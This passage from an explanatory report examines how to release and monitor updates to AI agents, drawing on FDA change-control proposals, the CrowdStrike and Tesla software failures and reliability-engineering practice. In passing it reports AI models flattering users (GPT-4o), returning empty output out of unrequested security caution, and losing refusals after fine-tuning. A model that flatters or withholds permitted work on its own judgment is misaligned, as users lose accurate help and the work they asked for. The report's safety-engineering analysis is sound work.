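The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is a reasonable exchange for mistakes that are frequent, visible and easy to correct, such as a badly worded summary that a doctor reads before using it, but a poor one for rare or irreversible harm. If a chatbot tells one patient in 10,000 to stay at home with a heart attack, monitoring will detect the fault only after some patients have been harmed, and perhaps not even then, because many may never report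 back.

The device maker also may not control the model. Many such products will run on a model from a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which can change it at any time. The maker can't describe an update in its plan if it doesn't know about the update. As Covington explains, the FDA would still hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and it asks how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect such changes. The simplest control is to keep using one version of the model for as long as the supplier offers it.

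The FDA also suggests a voluntary file where a model's developer could give the agency confidential information for device makers to cite. Each maker would then not have to investigate the same model. But the file would need a new entry for every version, and it couldn't show how the model behaves with a particular maker's prompt and tools, which caused Nubank's problem with GPT-5.

The plans are least suited to agents that learn while they work. The FDA will consider updates that software installs automatically, and it encourages makers to set firm boundaries for them. A boundary for the monitor could be a range for its alarm threshold. If an agent writes its own notes and tools, its maker will find it hard to state in advance which notes are acceptable, because a note that looks harmless can lead to a bad refund months later.

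Limiting what the agent can do is easier than limiting what it can learn. The parcel shop could write a plan that allows retraining on cases from new couriers, provided the agent still checks identities as reliably as the first approved version. Separate software would enforce the refund limit and block unverified requests for addresses. A new tool or a higher refund limit would fall outside the plan and would each need separate approval, like the monitor's new ability to predict instability.

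## CrowdStrike and Tesla: what carries over from software releases

A change control plan sets limits on an update before anyone builds it. Most software doesn't need one, and its makers rely on release practices developed after earlier failures. Two faulty updates show how much those practices matter. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a single file. In October 2021, Tesla released driver-assistance software that could make a car brake for no reason, and began withdrawing it the next day.

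Software release practices assume that a change has local effects, that failures are visible, that the same input gives the same output, and that the old version still works with current data. None of these assumptions holds reliably for language models.

### One file sent to every customer

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of an attack. Its sensor, the part installed on each machine, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike occasionally released new versions of the sensor's code, which included its machine-learning models. It also sent out small configuration files describing new attack patterns, 10 to 12 times a day.

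According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released two new patterns at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. One of them crashed the machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which listed 21 fields for this type of pattern, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had caused no harm since February because every earlier pattern accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never looked for one. One of the new patterns required a particular value in that field. When the sensor tried to read the missing 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

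All 12 automated test cases had accepted any value in the last field, and so had the four patterns released in March and April. A validation program checked the new patterns, but on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), a CrowdStrike executive told Congress that the company had used its validation process for a decade without such an incident, but that record was little evidence about a kind of pattern nobody had released before.

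New sensor code went to CrowdStrike's staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The configuration files went to all customers at once, Meyers confirmed in a hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). They also had less quality assurance than code, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new attacks, and it classed the files as data rather than code. A hospital that chose to stay on an older sensor still got the file immediately, and its machines could crash if that sensor was version 7.11 or later.

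CrowdStrike released its machine-learning models in stages but not the files that the sensor read alongside them. AI companies can easily make the same mistake. xAI tested each new model twice but still released a faulty update to the code that assembled Grok's prompt. Approval of a particular combination of software and files also goes out of date quickly. Microsoft's certification programme tested each sensor release with that day's configuration files, but CrowdStrike updated those files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024).

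Releasing the file in stages would have delayed it only briefly, because a crash shows within minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the other customers would have gone without one new pattern for that hour. The company now releases these files in stages, and customers can choose to get them early, wait or refuse them. Meyers warned that those who wait will lack the latest information about threats.

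### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired over ten days

CrowdStrike withdrew the file, which protected machines that had not yet received it. A machine that had already crashed needed to download the corrected file, but the sensor loads early in startup, so the machine could crash again before the download finished. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, because the machine would get online faster than over Wi-Fi and might download the corrected file in time.

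If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. At the hearing, a congressman from Mississippi said rural offices could have waited days for the right technician. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of sensors were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call systems had trouble. An insurer estimated the cost at $5.4 billion, a figure quoted at the hearing.

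In the earlier formula for expected harm, $T$ ends when somebody withdraws the update. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after only 78 minutes, but its customers' losses continued until their machines worked again. A company should therefore measure time to withdrawal and time to recovery separately.

If CrowdStrike's sensor had gone back to its previous configuration file after two failed starts, most machines could probably have recovered without a technician. Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed Windows machines with an update in 2007. Symantec then added a way for machines to recover automatically, began releasing updates gradually and moved code out of the kernel.

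### Tesla's weekend

Tesla releases experimental software to drivers through a limited beta programme. The faulty update was version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, which assists a driver but does not make the car autonomous (Claims Journal, 2021). Tesla's filing with the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), gives the cause and the timing.

The fault could appear when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips was asleep. The chips could lose contact, and the neural networks that process video then ran less consistently. The networks sometimes calculated negative speeds for other vehicles, and the car responded with a false collision warning or emergency braking. Sudden braking could cause the car behind to hit the Tesla.

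| Date in October 2021 | What Tesla did |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23, late | Released the update to the beta group |
| Sunday 24, morning | Began receiving reports from drivers |
| Within hours | Cancelled pending installations, and disabled the two features or restored older software on affected cars |
| Sunday evening | Reproduced the fault, found the cause and wrote a correction |
| Monday 25, morning | Began sending out the correction after testing it overnight |
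| Tuesday 26 | Decided to declare a recall |

Tesla counted 39 reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries. It put the number of vehicles at 11,704 in its first filing and raised it to 11,728 in an amended filing in December. Tesla also reported in the first filing that all but 17 cars had the corrected software or a later version by 29 October.

Tesla recovered faster than CrowdStrike largely because its cars could still receive software. The limited release also kept the number of affected cars small. But a much smaller trial might have missed the fault. About one car in 300 produced a report, so a trial of 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report, compared with 96% for a trial of 1,000.

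Tesla's tests had missed the particular sequence of events that triggered the fault. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code similarly missed a bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. A test that started from a freshly opened system could not have found either fault.

### Six practices and what they assume

The table lists the main practices and how well each transfers to AI agents.

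| Practice | What it assumes | For models |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | A failure shows up in the first group | Works for obvious faults; others need someone to grade conversations |
| Feature flags | Operators can switch off one function separately | Works for tools and permissions, but not for habits in the weights |
| Regression tests | Effects are local and results repeatable | Needs repeated runs and the full safety set |
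| Error budgets | Operators can count failures and treat them alike | Works only for minor failures |
| Tested rollback | The old version works with current data | Needs a rehearsal with current memories, and an old version that still exists |
| Blameless incident reports | People speak openly if they don't fear punishment | Works without change |

A feature flag is a setting that turns one function on or off without a new release. Tesla had something like this for its two collision features. The parcel shop could turn off its agent's refund tool and let the agent keep answering questions. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a "Big Red Button", a similar emergency control for a whole change.

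Switching a feature off has drawbacks too. For part of that weekend, some Tesla drivers had no automatic emergency braking. If the shop switched off its agent's refunds, it would need staff ready to handle them. The shop also can't switch off flattery or carelessness, because training spreads such habits through the same weights that hold the agent's useful skills. An added instruction may reduce them, as OpenAI's stopgap did with GPT-4o, but it doesn't remove them.

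Incident reports carry over most easily from software releases to AI agents because they concern people. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends that teams write one after any rollback, data loss or monitoring failure, and look for causes without blaming individuals, since people hide problems if they expect punishment. One Google engineer took down a critical service for four minutes, rolled the change back at once, and received two bonuses for handling it well.

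Google's standard would have required a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o update even if OpenAI had fixed it within an hour, because users noticed a problem that monitoring had missed. For an agent, the report should also keep the conversations, prompt, memories and model version involved, since engineers may be unable to recreate them later. Companies also need to read each other's reports. Swalwell wanted to know whether CrowdStrike had considered Symantec's failure when it designed its own process.

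### Small changes with wide effects

Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends small, self-contained releases, which take less work and are easier to reverse. In Google's experience, most incidents follow a change to a program or its configuration, so the advice should apply to both. Google once changed YouTube's caching without a canary because the engineers were "pretty sure" the change was safe, and it disrupted the service for 13 minutes.

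Engineers can do a lot to keep the effects of ordinary code local. CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, so a similar faulty pattern should no longer crash the computer. These barriers aren't perfect. In Tesla's case, a problem with waking a chip affected the brakes.

A model's weights have no comparable barriers, as the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning showed. A team that changes how its agent describes delivery times should therefore also test whether it still protects addresses. Qi and colleagues warn that a minor error early in an agent's task can cascade into actions with serious consequences.

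Regression tests rerun old cases to check that a change hasn't broken them. Google's *Testing for Reliability* explains that as tests cover more of the code, each change brings less uncertainty. Engineers can measure how much of a program's code their tests run, but nobody has an equivalent measure for the situations in which a language model might be used, so passing many tests is weaker evidence that a change to the model hasn't broken anything.

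Small updates still make it easier to find the cause of a problem. If the shop changes one line of the prompt and complaints double the next day, it knows where to look first. For the same reason, Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time.

### Failures that users don't report

Staged rollout works well for faults that the first group of users notices and reports quickly. A crashed computer is easy to notice, and Tesla's cars sounded a chime and displayed a message when they braked by mistake. But if an agent gives a customer's address to a stranger, neither the agent nor the stranger is likely to report it.

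Google suggests using no more than about a dozen metrics for a canary, chosen by how well they indicate problems users would notice. Too many metrics cause false alarms, and operators may then ignore the canary. This advice is sensible for a web service, but an agent also needs measures of problems that users don't notice, or that they even enjoy. The shop could have staff read 200 canary conversations a day and count missed identity checks and unjustified refunds.

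Google's multi-stage canary fits agents well. The first stage is small and uses the clearest signals, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages reach more users, which makes subtler measures more reliable. Google also advises that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work. Loading a web page takes seconds, but if the shop's agent spends ten days following up a lost parcel, a three-day canary won't include a complete case.

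*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that compares key metrics during a change, so that the release can be continued, rolled back or referred to a human. Updates to AI agents will need human review more often. For example, if the new version refuses 3% more refunds, someone has to find out whether it has become stricter or more accurate.

An error budget is the amount of failure a company accepts in a given period. If the shop wants 99.9% of its 300,000 monthly conversations to finish without an error, its budget is 300 failures a month. DatacenterDynamics' *How to monitor your data center like a Google SRE* explains that when a risky release uses up the budget, engineers have grounds to halt further releases and work on reliability. Because teams agree on the budget in advance, they don't have to argue during every incident about whether to stop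 releasing.

The error budget treats failures as roughly interchangeable. This is reasonable for slow replies and failed lookups, but one disclosed address matters more than 300 slow replies. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* traces error budgets to the observation that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. An agent's disclosures and irreversible payments belong with those exceptions and need separate limits. A budget is also misleading if failures go undetected. The shop could have 300 failures left in its budget at the end of the month only because no customer complained.

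### When the same test gives a different result

Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault reliably within a day, so they could test the repair by running the same sequence on the new software. They could no longer produce the false braking. But language models usually choose words partly at random, so an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time, even if nothing has changed. TechTarget (2025) quotes Niall Murphy, a co-author of Google's book on reliability engineering, as saying that operators now have to manage systems by probability because they are no longer deterministic.

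Regression tests therefore need several runs per case. If an update makes an agent skip the identity check in 10% of attempts at one task, a single run will miss the fault nine times out of ten. The shop would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it.

Requiring every test to pass also stops working. If 100 test cases each succeed 95% of the time on an acceptable version, the chance that all of them succeed in one run is about 0.6%, so the gate would reject nearly every update. The shop should compare success rates for ordinary quality, but it can still require zero failures for serious harms, where even one failure deserves an investigation.

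Repeating tests doesn't make up for missing cases. CrowdStrike could have run its 12 tests any number of times without finding the fault, because none of them required a particular value in the last field. The company has since written such tests for every field. An agent's tests also need varied cases, such as customers who change their minds, return after an hour or send a photo.

Google also recommends reproducible builds, which let engineers make the same program again from the same source code. This fails for many trained models because, as Cao and colleagues found, repeating the same training with a different random seed can change how often a model refuses. To be sure it can restore an earlier version, a company has to keep that version's checkpoint, because it may be unable to recreate the model from the training data alone.

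### Rehearsing the rollback

After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to test rollback as well as updates. Google describes a convenient method called blue/green deployment, in which a company runs the old and new versions side by side. It can reverse an update by sending users back to the old version, but running both takes twice the computing resources.

Redirecting users to an agent's old version doesn't restore any memories that the two versions share. The shop should therefore rehearse a rollback by copying the current memories, connecting the old version to the copy and running the full safety tests. It could do this before every major release, when a failure would do no harm.

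The machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage could not fetch the repair because the faulty software stopped them from running long enough. An agent that manages its own updates could get stuck in the same way if a bad version stops it from installing the next one. The program that restores old versions should therefore run separately from the agent, and rollback rehearsals should include an agent that has stopped responding.

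### Freezing a model that another company runs

A software team that uses somebody else's library can record the exact version and keep a copy, so that the library stays the same until the team changes it. Engineers call this version pinning. A company can pin an open model in the same way if it stores both the weights and the software that runs them.

A company that uses a hosted model has only the model's name to put in its requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that the provider can change the weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address the company uses. Even a promise to keep the weights fixed would not have prevented Claude's server faults of August 2025.

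A fixed version can also disappear, as GPT-4o did from ChatGPT. A company whose agent depends on a retired model has to update by the provider's deadline and can't roll back to the old model if the new one fails.

Before relying on a fixed version, the shop should therefore check the provider's terms for what the version name covers, how long the model will remain available, and how much notice the provider gives before retiring it. Suppose the notice is 60 days. If the shop needs two weeks to adapt its prompt and 37 days for the A/B test described earlier, which could detect a doubling of a one-in-10,000 harm, it has nine days left to fix any problems it finds. The shop should instead test each successor as soon as the provider releases it.

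Pinning also carries a safety risk, because a pinned model doesn't get fixes. A company that had pinned the flattering version of GPT-4o would still have had the fault after OpenAI withdrew that version from ChatGPT. CrowdStrike's customers face the same choice when they delay updates that cover new attack patterns. For an agent that handles money, it is usually better to pin the model and review newer versions on a regular schedule than to accept every change immediately.

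The shop can also watch for unannounced changes by sending the model the same test requests every day. Suppose it sends 60, the model normally answers 95% correctly, and seven or more failures raise an alarm. If the success rate fell to 85%, the shop would have about an 82% chance of noticing on the first day. It would also get a false alarm about once a month, so it should repeat the test before acting. A test this small would not detect a drop of one or two points.

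### Contracts, tests and gates

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies inspect a hosted model themselves, as they would a part from a supplier. Chishti and colleagues argue that a provider can't anticipate what each customer's application needs, so the customer has to define those needs. Their process has three components.

**Production contracts** are the company's own rules for what the model must do, with a threshold for each requirement. They don't bind the provider. **Risk-based tests** group cases by the harm a failure could cause and score each group separately. **Compatibility gates** compare those scores with the contracts and trigger a review if any group falls short. The company may then adapt its prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

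In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass some mandatory tests and more than 95% of tests on complex database code. Its structured data must always follow the required format, and it may commit no security violations. An excellent score on database code can't compensate for a security hole, the same principle behind the separate protected measures in Evidence-Governed Evolution. Unlike in Evidence-Governed Evolution, these thresholds come from judgement, without a calculation of how often a bad update would pass by chance.

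The researchers tried the approach on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 requests for code that checks passwords and logins, validates data, or produces structured output such as JSON. They ran each request three to five times through Claude's website and checked the answers mostly by hand.

Code for logins and databases remained stable, but structured output changed more often. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the request called for Python. Opus 4.5 added extra descriptive data around its output. On a request with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while three newer models returned it empty because of security concerns. A person could easily cope with any of these answers, but software that reads them might stop working.

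Chishti and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A drop like this would cause an outage for an agent's builder whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming or had only added extra text that stopped correct code from running.

The method can find real incompatibilities, but the results are weak evidence for the broader argument. The paper lists examples without success rates, so readers can't tell how often the failures occurred or whether an average score would have hidden them. Most of the comparisons were also between models with different names, so they are more relevant to planned upgrades than to silent changes.

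The one suspected silent change is hard to interpret. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's infrastructure had changed. But a model that fails 10% of the time would pass five runs in a row 59% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. The website also didn't show the exact version number, which could have settled the question.

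The gates also use too few runs to establish that a model follows a format every time, since even five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of 45% at 95% confidence. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a set of requests covers enough of a model's behaviour.

A gate can block an update only if the company decides when to install it. If the provider changes a model under the same name, customers are already using the new version when the first test fails. The tests can then only detect the problem, so the company needs a fallback it has already tested. The shop could keep a second model from another provider ready, or let staff take over refunds while the agent answers questions. The second model would need its own prompt, for the reason Nubank discovered when it moved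 to GPT-5, and the shop would have to rerun the tests on it whenever the agent's tools changed.
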